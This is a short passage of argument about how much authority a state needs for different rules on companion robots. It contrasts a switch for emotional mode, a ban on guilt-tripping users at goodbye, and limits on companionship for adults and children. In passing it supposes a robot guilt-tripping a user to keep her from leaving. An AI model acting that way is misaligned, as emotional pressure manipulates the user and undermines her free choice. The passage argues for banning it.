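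A state also needs less authority for some clauses than for others. Requiring a switch for emotional mode imposes almost nothing on a user who likes her robot to be affectionate, because she can leave it on. Banning the robot from guilt-tripping her when she says goodbye protects her ability to choose. Both rules could be justified to people with very different ideas about robots, and even to people who distrust the government that wrote them. A limit on excessive companionship overrides what she chooses even without such pressure. There is a case for doing that to a child, whose judgement is still developing. For a competent adult, the ministry would have to show that it knows better than she does how she should spend her time.
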